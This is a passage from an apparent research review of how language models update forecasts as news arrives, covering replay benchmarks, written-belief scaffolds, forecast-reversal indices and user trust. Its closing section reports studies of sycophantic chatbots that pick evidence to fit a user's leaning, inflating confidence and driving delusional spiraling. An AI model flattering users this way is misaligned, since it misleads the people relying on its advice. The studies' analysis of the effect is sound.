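*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error. The "information gap" is the difference between the best forecast from everything published so far and the best forecast from what the model has found. The "reporting gap" is the difference between that second forecast and the model's actual answer. Suppose all the news supports 80%, the headline alone supports 60%, and the model, having found only the headline, forecasts 55%. The model is 25 points below the forecast that all the news supports, with 20 points from the information gap and 5 from the reporting gap. Underreaction to the headline is part of the reporting gap, but a comparison with the crowd's forecast combines both gaps.

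Ye and colleagues also show that outcomes can be a useful standard for training. They trained a model on 1,028 resolved events, scoring its forecasts from different dates against what happened. On later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that sums the errors over all possible answers. So rewarding a model based on outcomes needn't teach it to claim certainty, provided the scoring rule is proper and there are many events.

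Economists test for underreaction by checking whether outcomes average higher than the forecast after it rises and lower after it falls. Researchers could run this test on EvolveCast's data, since its questions have known outcomes. It is a better way to judge whether models generally revise their forecasts too little than comparing their changes with the crowd's, because it requires no assumption about what the crowd had read.

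A change in the crowd's forecast is more useful for checking a single update when one announcement clearly caused it and the crowd responded quickly, which crowds often fail to do. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a market forecast that jumped to between 95% and 99% when Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. A model that read the announcement and barely changed its forecast would probably be wrong.

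### Stronger models

EvolveCast tested models far weaker than those of late 2026. The studies below measure how stronger models change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but they don't repeat EvolveCast's comparison with a crowd.

Jhang tested 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models read a photo caption and estimated the probability of a statement about the scene, with or without an extra sentence that people had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. In all 15 set-ups, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. When the prompt introduced the extra sentence with "Someone said that", the estimates moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the set-ups. Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should be here. The labels give only the correct direction of each update, so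 Jhang makes no claim about underreaction or overreaction.

The experiment also shows that the question format can hide an update. Models asked for a single probability often answered 5% or less, or 95% or more, which left little room to move further. In every set-up, they gave these extreme answers less often when asked for five weighted estimates.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) varied the strength of the evidence. A model estimated the risk that a patient would need invasive ventilation within 24 hours, then received evidence that the patient's breathing was getting better or worse. Stronger evidence produced larger changes in the estimate in over 97% of cases, and neutral or repeated information had little effect. But the model didn't respond equally to evidence of improvement and deterioration.

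Models overreacted to new evidence in the studies where researchers could judge the size of the changes. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5 judged scientific hypotheses as up to 16 pieces of evidence arrived. Their judgments moved in the right direction on average, but too far. Akke and colleagues found the same pattern in chemistry and biology.

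*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) seems to point the other way. It found that after reading news sources, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave forecasts that were more cautious than market prices. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the models changed their forecasts, and it covers only events that happened. For those events, any forecaster less certain than the market looks too cautious.

These studies show that stronger models respond to evidence, but they don't establish how well the models judge the strength of a news report. A sentence written to make a statement more likely is easier to interpret than an article whose relevance is uncertain. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models relied on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest reports.

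### A forecaster that writes down its belief

In EvolveCast, the second prompt doesn't contain the model's first forecast, so the model makes two separate forecasts instead of revising the first. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which keeps a written belief consisting of a probability, a level of confidence, short summaries of the evidence on each side, and a list of open questions. It revises this belief while researching a single forecast, whereas *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lets models carry a similar notebook from one forecast date to the next.

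In each cycle, a language model reads the question and the record of everything it has done so far. In a single response, it rewrites its belief to account for the latest search result, explains any change in the probability, and chooses the next action, such as another search. The program carries out the action, tries to filter out anything from after the forecast date, and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the model submits a forecast or reaches the ten-step limit. The system runs this process five times per question and combines the five forecasts.

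One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% when the model found the order and found that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches, but the model then submitted 28% on the grounds that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to update. The site didn't make the change in time.

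The last drop came without a new search result. According to Murphy, the model had already found the relevant facts but only put them together in its final reasoning. So 65% was too high for the evidence it had, and a user who saw the forecast one step earlier would have got a much worse answer. The model missed the point about the maps in the other four runs, and the five forecasts averaged 57%.

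To test whether the written belief helps, Murphy removed it and had the model work only from the record of its searches. Murphy measured the results on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, removing the belief lowered the score by 5.1 points, while removing web search lowered it by 3.4. That version calculated the index from the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper score, but removing the belief also worsened a proper logarithmic score.

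Without the written belief, the system scored lower (71) than the same model answering immediately with no search or other tools (74). Losing its notes shouldn't make a system that can search do worse than one that can't, so removing the belief may have disrupted something else too. A revised version of the paper calculates the index from the average Brier score and reports smaller benefits. The written belief added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4, the estimated effect was −0.4 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An increase from 67 to 70 on the revised index means that the Brier score falls from 0.109 to 0.090.

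These scores measure only the final forecasts, so they can't show whether each revision was the right size. The written belief might help mainly by improving the choice of searches. It could also hurt, because Kumaran and colleagues found that a model that is shown its own earlier answer becomes too confident in it.

### Why it isn't exact Bayesian inference

In the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the model reads each search result and writes a new probability. An exact Bayesian update would multiply the odds by the result's likelihood ratio, given all the earlier results, but the system never calculates that ratio, and nothing forces the new probability to follow Bayes's rule. Murphy therefore says that the process only resembles Bayesian updating, and calls the written belief a "working-memory scaffold". The model also still sees all its earlier search results, so it could count a report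 twice, once in its summary and again in the original text.

Murphy also tried a version that does apply Bayes's rule. For each search result, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen and, separately, if the event weren't. The program adds 0.5 to each rating and divides the first by the second to get a likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 3 give 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4, which would raise a forecast from 40% to 62%.

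Search results often repeat one another, so the program weakens each ratio by raising it to a power below one. The best version used a power of 0.35, which turns 2.4 into about 1.4 and raises the same forecast only to 48%. On 80 questions, that version scored 65.7 on the revised Brier Index, compared with 63.1 for never updating and 70.4 for the written belief. It did worse than the written belief even though Murphy chose the power that worked best on those same questions. However, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash supplied the ratings, while the main system usually runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so better likelihood estimates might narrow the gap.

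## Language models that follow the news for weeks

Murphy's system can revise its forecast several times, but only on a single date. Someone who follows the dockworkers' dispute for six weeks also has to decide when to look for news and what to remember from earlier searches. Researchers could test this by asking models about real future events, but they would have to wait for the events to happen and couldn't repeat the test with a newer model. Many therefore use replay environments, which release old news in date order while a model forecasts events whose outcomes the researchers already know.

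### How a replay works

FutureSim, by Goel and colleagues, has a language model forecast events in a simulation that runs from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. The model receives 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's next prime minister, and an archive of 7.1 million news articles from before the start date. It can search the archive, keep notes, and submit up to five possible answers to each question, each with a probability. When it finishes for the day, it gives a command that moves the date forward. The program then adds the next day's articles and shows the model the outcome and its score for any question that has resolved. The model chooses which questions to work on, so it may revise a forecast every day or never return to it.

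*Forecast-Dojo* gives the model one event at a time and fixes the forecast dates in advance. Its main test uses 230 events from Polymarket, each with three or more forecast dates, for a total of 797. On each date the model starts a new conversation, researches the event in an archive that ends that day, and gives a probability for every possible outcome. All models forecast the same events on the same dates, so their results are easier to compare. But because the dates are fixed, the test can't show whether the model would have found the news without being prompted.

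### How the future leaks in

A replay is fair only if the model receives no information from after the simulated date. Goel and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with an ordinary search engine. One of their questions was which country's skier would win silver in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics. On the simulated date of 30 January, a model used the search engine Brave to look for pages from that month. It got back a fan-written page dated 9 January whose summary already listed the medallists of the February race. Someone had presumably added the results without the date changing.

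FutureSim therefore cuts the model off from the internet and gives it copies of articles that a web crawler saved at the time. Saved copies still need reliable dates. *Forecast-Dojo* uses the publication date for 59% of its articles, the date of the last edit for 28%, and the date of the crawl for the rest. An article published on Monday and edited on Thursday could be dated Monday but include news from Thursday, so another model checks whether the articles found for an event reveal its outcome.

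Saved archives also leave out much of the web. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combine an archive with a live search in a test called FABench. A separate model reads each web page, without seeing the question, and withholds the page if it contains information from after the forecast date or if its timing is unclear. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 with later information that the model had let through. These leaks probably had little effect on the results, because the archive alone, which holds only pages saved before the forecast date, produced about four fifths of the improvement that models got from research.

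The answer to a question can also be public before the forecast is made. Goel and colleagues generate their questions from news articles that report the answers. One draft question was which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at an April 2026 meeting on measles. The agency named Mexico in January, and a model with web access judged that the answer had been clear since November 2025. The researchers discarded the question because anyone answering it in February could simply have looked it up.

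### Three months in FutureSim

GPT 5.5 did best, with its top answer correct on 25% of the questions. The questions were hard because they offered no answer choices, and the researchers had removed those that models could answer confidently from old news. Four leading models all got the same 33 questions right and all missed the same 229. The project's website, OpenForecaster, describes the scores as a lower bound, since a larger archive and better tools would raise them.

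All the models became more accurate as the simulation went on, but their probabilities were often poor. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored below zero when run in the software their developers recommend. A blank answer scores zero. GPT 5.5 scored above zero but still seemed overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final top answer was wrong, or about 68 questions, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%. It got only about 82 questions right, so even if it gave every correct answer at least 50%, no more than 55% of the answers with such probabilities were right. Some of the wrong ones had probabilities above 75%.

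In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus submitted forecasts on the first day, then moved the date forward until the simulation ended without revising them, so Goel and colleagues added instructions that encouraged revision. DeepSeek then revised almost every forecast and improved substantially. How often a model updates its forecasts therefore depends partly on its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory.

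To measure the value of new evidence, the researchers ran GPT 5.5 again without adding any articles after the first day. Its final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% in the original run. It kept revising its forecasts, grew more confident, and ended with a score below zero. Without new evidence, its revisions should have averaged zero. It could still have found old articles that it hadn't read, but those should have improved its score, not made it worse.

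### Recovering from a poor start

Goel and colleagues gave five models the same starting forecasts, taken from Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest of the five, in a file that presented them as each model's own. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 by less, and Qwen hardly at all. All five still scored below zero at the end, although GPT 5.5, Opus and DeepSeek had finished well above zero in the same harness when they started from their own forecasts. The models also had information showing that their forecasts were scoring below zero as questions resolved.

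Goel and colleagues conclude that the models can't move away from bad initial anchors. But the instructions probably contributed, because they told the model not to forecast a question again from scratch without specific new evidence, and to skip questions that had none. Suppose the inherited forecast gives a 60% chance to a politician who never had a realistic chance. No new article may ever mention that politician, so a model that follows the instructions will leave the forecast at 60%. Keeping an inherited forecast is sensible if it summarises earlier evidence, but these forecasts reflected a weaker model's mistakes. The poor scores should still have made the models less confident in the forecasts that remained.

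The models did better on the 46 questions that every model revised at least once, where scores rose quickly. As the researchers point out, those questions probably had unusually clear news, but the result suggests that much of the problem was that models left bad forecasts alone. Repeating the experiment with an instruction to reconsider every inherited forecast would show how much the instructions mattered.

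### Asking afresh

In another experiment, GPT 5.5 forecast each question separately, one day before it resolved, without seeing its earlier forecasts. Its top answer was correct 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it had followed all the questions through the simulation, a difference of about 21 questions. Both versions could use the same news by the end, so following the questions for weeks seems to have made the model less accurate.

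Anchoring on old forecasts or divided attention could explain this. In the simulation, the model had to divide its effort among up to 330 open questions and may not have returned to some for weeks. In the fresh version, a separate prompt directed it to each question just before the answer came out. A stale forecast gets the same final score whether the model reread it and kept it or never looked at it again.

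*Forecast-Dojo* tested the same model, GPT-5.5, on one event at a time. In one setting the model started afresh on every date, and in another it received a notebook containing its previous assessment and evidence. Its accuracy was 57.69% without the notebook and 57.68% with it. The average includes each event's first date, when the notebook is still empty, but excluding those dates could hardly make so small a difference large. So when GPT-5.5 forecasts one event at a time, seeing its earlier view does little harm to its accuracy. This suggests that most of the gap in FutureSim comes from divided attention.

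The comparison isn't decisive, because the notebook also contains useful evidence, which may make up for some anchoring, and because *Forecast-Dojo* lists the possible outcomes while FutureSim doesn't. A direct test would be to give GPT 5.5 the FutureSim questions one at a time and show it its old forecast for only half of them. Any difference between the two halves would come from anchoring.

The fresh forecasts had the right top answer more often, but their Brier scores were not significantly better. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a poor distribution of probabilities over the possible answers. Asking GPT 5.5 again shortly before the event therefore helps a user who wants the most likely answer, but does little for one who needs a reliable probability.

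### Falling further behind the market

*Forecast-Dojo* tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Its Brier scores are on the original scale, from 0 (best) to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. The table shows average scores at the beginning and end of each event's forecasting period.

| Forecaster | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without research tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
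| Models that start afresh on each date | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The models that could do research clearly used the news. All twelve improved when they started from scratch on each date, while models without tools stayed near the score they would get by giving every outcome equal probability. But the market improved by 0.159 and the models by only 0.064, so the market's lead more than doubled, from 0.073 to 0.168.

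Part of this may come from the choice of dates. The researchers divided each event's life into periods and picked one date from each, weighting how far the market moved that day at 0.7 and the total amount of news published at 0.3. Suppose the dockworkers' talks collapse on a Tuesday and the market goes from 40% to 67%. Tuesday is then likely to be a test date. If the archive's first article about the collapse is from Wednesday, the model will still be at 40% on Tuesday and look badly out of date. By Thursday, both might have been at 67%. Choosing such dates helps the test detect short delays, but it exaggerates how far behind a model is on an ordinary day.

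The choice of events also affects the comparison. If the market's changes on an event added up to less than 50 points, the researchers kept the event only if the overall movement was towards the eventual outcome. This makes the market's improvement look larger than it was, because it removes events with small moves in the wrong direction. But they also removed events on which the market's probability for the right answer had been close to 100%, which makes its scores look worse. Together these rules removed 45 of 423 events, so they can't account for most of the difference. A later step kept only events with enough evidence in the archive, which probably helped the models.

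Traders may also have known more, because they could read social media, specialist websites and other sources missing from the archive. The widening gap therefore shows that a model with this archive is a poor substitute for the market near the end of an event, but not that the model misjudged the articles it read.

### Do the changes follow the evidence?

To find out when the models improved, the researchers estimated how much evidence had appeared between one date and the next by counting the notebook items dated within that period. For each model they used only the other models' notebooks, so that its own note-taking couldn't affect the count. The scores of models that started afresh improved by an average of 0.007 in the quarter of periods with the least new evidence and 0.071 in the quarter with the most, as one would expect from forecasters who respond to news.

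A perfect forecaster's expected improvement equals the expected squared change in its forecast, so these numbers can be converted into percentage points. On a yes/no question, an improvement of 0.071 on this scale corresponds to a typical change of 19 points, and 0.007 to a change of 6 points. If a model's forecasts moved by more than that, some of the movement was noise or overreaction. An evaluator could check the saved forecasts for this.

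Models that recorded more of the new evidence tended to improve more from the first date to the last, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the twelve models. The number of searches was a weaker predictor, at 0.31. These results can't show that recording more evidence causes better forecasts, because the sample is small and stronger models are probably better at both finding evidence and using it. But the two correlations suggest that a model gains little from searching more unless it recognises what matters in the results.

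*RAP* (2026) tests more directly whether changes come at the right time. On a series of dates, it asks models which research topics are gaining attention and which will gain it next. If a model's answers respond to the evidence, shuffling them among the dates should make them less accurate. This happened for questions about the present, but for questions about the future, shuffling improved the Brier scores in every combination of model and task except one. The models changed their forecasts from date to date, but the changes mostly made them worse, which shows that a series of forecasts can look responsive without following the evidence. Trends in research may be unusually hard to predict, so the same models might do better on elections or strikes.

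### How often to look

People who make frequent small revisions to their forecasts tend to be more accurate, partly because they follow the news more closely. In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 took the most actions and did best, while GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions and did poorly. But the forecasting task in ReLiveGym, by Jin and colleagues, suggests that models should not always revise as often as possible.

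Jin and colleagues tested eight models with different ways of deciding when to work. A model could choose how long to sleep, write a program that watched the news and woke it when something happened, or work on a regular schedule with the option to add extra times. On their scale, a perfect score is 100, always forecasting the base rate scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores −56.

| How the model wakes | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
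|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses how long to sleep | −7 | 15 | 17 |
| Writes a program to watch the news | −3 | 32 | 34 |
| Follows a schedule | −20 | 7 | −5 |

Models woke most often when they followed the schedule, and seven of the eight scored worse that way than when they chose how long to sleep. Jin and colleagues report that the scheduled models repeatedly moved their forecasts towards yes or no and ended up confident but wrong on many questions.

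A small bias can have this effect if it recurs often enough. Suppose a model puts the chance of a strike at 60%. Each day it rereads the same reports, gives them slightly more weight, and multiplies its odds by 1.2. After twenty days without news, its forecast will be 98%. Each change is only a few points, so someone who looked only at the size of the steps might take the model for a careful forecaster. GPT 5.5 showed the same drift in FutureSim when no new articles arrived. The entrenchment that He and colleagues found when models reason without new information could explain both cases.

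If this is right, the number of revisions matters less than whether each one follows new evidence. GPT 5.5's many actions in FutureSim included thousands of searches, so it had reasons to revise its predictions. Waking the model with a program that monitors the news should also be safer than waking it on a schedule, because the model then runs only when there is something to read. The two GPT models did best with such a program, but Qwen3.7 Plus did much worse with one than with either alternative.

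The evidence is limited, however. Only 35 questions count towards the score, and all the models forecast the same ones, so a few surprising outcomes could have affected them all in the same way. With so few questions, a single forecast of 99% that turns out wrong lowers the score by about 17 points if the model holds it throughout, which is more than the average difference of 13 points between the schedule and free choice. Jin and colleagues ran each combination three to six times, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on the schedule had a standard deviation of 24 points.

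Scheduled models and models that sleep differ in how they resume work as well as in how often they wake. A scheduled model works through a short, separate session each time, while a model that sleeps continues where it left off. An experiment could isolate the effect of frequency by keeping the schedule and changing only how often it wakes the model. Including some days with no new articles would show directly whether the forecasts drift.

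Models that choose when to act can fail in the opposite way, by sleeping too long. In one of Jin and colleagues' other tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to deliver a summary of popular posts every day. It did so for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing summaries on the last day. In a task about predicting which posts would become popular, models often set a sleep interval at the start and never changed it, even when it was clearly too long. A forecaster that did this would miss important news, however well it judged the articles it read.

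### What memory changes

A model that follows a question for weeks can't fit everything it has read in its context window, so it needs notes. The three studies tested different kinds of notes.

| Study | What the model could keep | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Notes on all the questions and lessons from those that had resolved | All three models tested did worse without it |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | A notebook on one event, with the current assessment, evidence and open questions | Six models scored better and six worse; research usually cost less |
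| Jin and colleagues | A daily record of past actions and their outcomes, in two tasks other than the forecasting one | Usually helped in one task, mixed in the other |

The amount of work a model has to do can explain much of the difference. In *Forecast-Dojo*, a model could make up to 400 tool calls on a single event and date, enough to find most of the old evidence again, so the notebook mainly saved it from repeating searches. GPT-5.5's average cost per forecast fell from $5.85 to $3.90, and the savings were largest when little had happened since the last date. A model in FutureSim has hundreds of questions open at once and can't research them all again every day, so whatever it doesn't write down may be lost.

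Memory can also make forecasts more stable. Goel and colleagues observed that when a search found only weak or old evidence, models with notes often kept a reasonable earlier forecast, while those without notes reasoned from scratch and moved too far towards a plausible alternative. This stability may be useful to someone who checks a forecast every day, even if the average score stays the same.

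But notes can also preserve mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw models treat their own earlier explanations and lessons as established facts, which led to overconfident errors. Kumaran and colleagues found something similar when a model could see its own previous answer. The problem may be worse in a notebook, because by week 4 the model can mistake a guess from week 1 for evidence. Ye and colleagues avoided this in their version of Murphy's system by erasing the written belief between dates, but that meant repeating the research. It might be better to keep the evidence and erase only the probability, so that the model has to work out a new forecast from the facts, though none of these studies compared the two approaches.

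Memory can improve a model's score without improving its judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in *Forecast-Dojo* improved from 0.554 to 0.546 with the notebook (lower is better). But the share of its answers that the program couldn't read also fell, from 4.5% to 0.5%, and those answers count as equal probabilities for all outcomes. When both versions gave a usable answer, the one with the notebook did very slightly worse.

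### Newer models and the market

FutureSim and *Forecast-Dojo* both used models older than GPT-6. FABench includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, all from September 2026. The models answer all 287 of its yes/no questions on the same simulated date, 1 July 2026, and 54 of the questions match ones on Polymarket. Without research, all eight main models did worse than the market's prices on those 54. With research, six were about level with the market, and the best three scored slightly higher.

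The best model was 2.7 points ahead on the Brier Index, or about 0.02 in the Brier score. That would be an important advantage if it lasted, but 54 questions are far too few to show that it would. FutureSearch, which runs its own forecasting system, considers even a lasting advantage of 0.01 substantial, but notes that detecting one is a separate problem. Some of the prices were also a weak standard, because half of the 33 questions that came directly from Polymarket had lifetime trading volumes of about $10,000 or less.

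Comparing a model's forecasts with and without research in FABench shows how it responds to everything it finds, although the benchmark doesn't have models revise their forecasts. On 41 questions, the models' average score was worse than always saying 50% without research and better with it. On 11 the reverse was true, and on another 76 the score was worse than that baseline either way. In one of the 41 questions where research helped, models without tools gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged, because it had done so many times before. After they read about a split vote and rising inflation, none gave more than 30%, and the bank raised the rate.

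The models' worst errors came from giving evidence the wrong weight. One question asked whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by mid-September. With only the archive, no model gave it more than a 40% chance. When the models searched the web instead, four of them gave it between 50% and 75%. Two of those four cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than a more recent statement by the head of the programme that the launch would come at the end of the year or later. The launch didn't happen in time. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to how specific a report is than to who issued it and when. On a question about the opening weekend of Disney's *Moana*, the models followed industry forecasts that were all too high. Weighing sources better would have improved the spacecraft forecasts, but probably not the film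 forecasts.

As in *Forecast-Dojo*, the models that found more evidence gained more from research. Kimi K3 read about seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one and gained 2.4. Opus was the most accurate model without tools, so it may have had less to learn, but across the eight models, accuracy without tools had little relation to the gain from research.

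The few published examples of a model tracking a market over time show mixed results. Goel and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 with Polymarket on several FutureSim questions. The model moved towards the right answer before the market did on the Super Bowl and the Portuguese presidential runoff. It lagged slightly behind the market on Nepal's prime minister, and did much worse on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. The researchers attribute the Nepal delay partly to the lack of social media posts in the archive.

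A model that is level with the market on one day also might not stay level. FABench's questions had a median of 62 days left to run. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the models were closest to the market early on and fell behind as an event's outcome approached. GPT-6 Astra might do the same, or its better use of evidence might let it keep up. Asking it the same 54 questions every week until they resolved would show whether it keeps up.

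## What good updating would require of AI advisors

An AI system that updates its forecasts well still has to present the changes to people making plans. Weather services have long had the same problem. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned on a Wednesday that destructive winds would arrive on Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but the forecasters didn't immediately downgrade the warning. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes the case and explains that forecasters sometimes hold back a change because they fear that inconsistency will reduce the public's trust in them.

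### Measuring reversals

Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Flip-Flop Index*, proposed a measure of how much a series of forecasts goes back and forth. For *n* forecasts of the same event, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ,

Flip-Flop Index = [(|f₂ − f₁| + |f₃ − f₂| + … + |fₙ − fₙ₋₁|) − (highest − lowest)] / (n − 2).

The first part is the forecast's total movement, and the second is the minimum movement needed to cover the same range. A series that only rises or only falls has an index of zero, so a deadline forecast that only falls, from 39.5% to 0%, receives no penalty.

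Suppose the forecast chance of rain on Saturday goes from 30% to 50% and then to 35%. The forecast moves a total of 35 points within a range of 20, and the flip-flop index is the difference, 15 points. *Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the index with someone who plans a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40% and a museum trip otherwise. With these forecasts, that person would change plans twice. So would anyone else whose threshold is between 35% and 50%, and the width of that range is the index of 15 points.

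In the strike example, Felix has an index of 39 points, Ruth 8 and Marta 0. The index doesn't use outcomes, so Marta gets the best possible score by ignoring the news. Griffiths and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure skill, and that too much stability can also be a sign of trouble. The index is also hard to compare between series of different lengths. If Felix repeated his last forecast for six more weeks, his index would fall to 16.

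Forecasts can be more stable without being less accurate. Griffiths and colleagues compared two sets of wind-direction forecasts for southern Australia in the winter of 2020. Over the last three days before the event, their index of forecast reversals was above 30 degrees for 2.5% of the official forecasts, which meteorologists adjust by hand, and for 0.5% of the automated ones, which blend several weather models. The automated forecasts were also slightly more accurate over those three days, so some of the official reversals were probably noise. But forecasts for northern Australia reversed more in summer than in winter, which the researchers attribute to the climate rather than a difference in skill.

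### Why sound forecasts reverse

Weather forecasters are reluctant to change a published forecast if they may have to change it back, according to Griffiths and colleagues. But correct forecasts often go back. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives two signals, each right 75% of the time. If the first supports the event, the forecast rises to 75%, and there is a 37.5% chance that the second will contradict the first and return the forecast to 50%. Because of these reversals, even a perfect forecaster has an average index of about 9 points.

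A forecaster who refused to reverse would still say 75% in those cases. That is 25 points too high and adds 0.06 to the expected Brier score. Waiting for the second signal before publishing would also prevent reversals, but users would not benefit from the first signal in the meantime.

Averaging today's forecast with last week's gives weight to a forecast made without the latest evidence. Averaging several answers that a language model gives on the same evidence avoids this problem, because it removes only noise.

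### Do people punish a changed forecast?

In three experiments by Burgeno and Joslyn, nearly 700 students advised schools on whether to close for snow. They saw a first forecast two days ahead and a second forecast one day ahead, decided, and learned how much snow fell. Then they rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. The second forecast either repeated the first or changed it, and was either exactly right or two inches off. The table gives the average ratings.

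| Second forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Changes lowered trust in every experiment, but errors lowered it more. The two middle rows matter most to a forecaster who must either switch to a better forecast or keep a worse one. In the first two experiments, people clearly preferred the forecast that changed and was right. In the third, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That experiment is also the fairest comparison, because every change and every error crossed the six-inch threshold for closing schools. So there is fairly good evidence that people mind errors more than changes, but the difference may be small.

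These experiments probably understate the harm of refusing to change a forecast. Burgeno and Joslyn made the second forecast right half the time whether or not it differed from the first, whereas real forecasts usually improve as the event approaches. Participants seemed to expect later forecasts to be better, since an extra inch in the second forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in the first raised them by little more than 0.1 inches at most.

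*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports a later experiment with 398 students and realistic forecasts from historical records. Larger changes slightly increased trust, while errors still reduced it. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change alerts people to uncertainty. But larger changes also tended to come with a higher probability of six inches or more (a correlation of 0.67), so people may have trusted those forecasts more because they made the decision easier.

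The half of the students who also saw the probability of at least six inches of snow trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions. This suggests that an advisor should give probabilities, but both studies were about amounts of snow. Burgeno and Joslyn warn that people may be less tolerant of inconsistent advice, such as an evacuation order that officials withdraw and then reissue.

### When a chatbot changes its answer

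Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, a separate "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally. On a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when another source did. Sen and Lee conclude that a chatbot can correct itself without damaging its credibility. However, no group talked to a Drew that made no mistake, so the experiment can't show whether Drew lost any trust.

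Drew also explained its correction. A user who gets a different answer without an explanation has reason to be suspicious. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant rejected ChatGPT's answer after noticing that it answered simple questions inconsistently. Such suspicion can be useful, because in nine of 13 cases where ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it.

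People are poor at noticing that an AI advisor is unreliable unless they learn the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the model that was always wrong was at least as persuasive.

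This problem is worse for forecasts. Participants in the feedback condition saw the correct answer within minutes, while a shipping firm that asks about a strike waits weeks for the outcome. Even then, the firm can learn little from a single outcome about whether 67% was a good forecast.

### Chatbots that agree too much

A chatbot can also distort its users' beliefs without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models an assistant that selects examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Suppose a user puts the chance of a strike at 60%, and the chatbot finds five genuine reports that each seem 1.5 times as likely if a strike is coming as if one isn't. A user who takes them for a fair sample will raise the estimate to 92%. But if the chatbot would have found five such reports whether or not a strike was coming, they are no evidence and the user should stay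 at 60%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that even a perfect reasoner can spiral into delusion while talking to such a chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared ordinary chats with more sycophantic ones and found that the two affected people's confidence in their initial leaning differently, by more than chance could explain. Rathje and others (2025), cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found that sycophantic AI makes attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence. An advisor that moves towards its user's beliefs therefore does double harm, because the user may then take the agreement as confirmation.

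### Answers that go out of date

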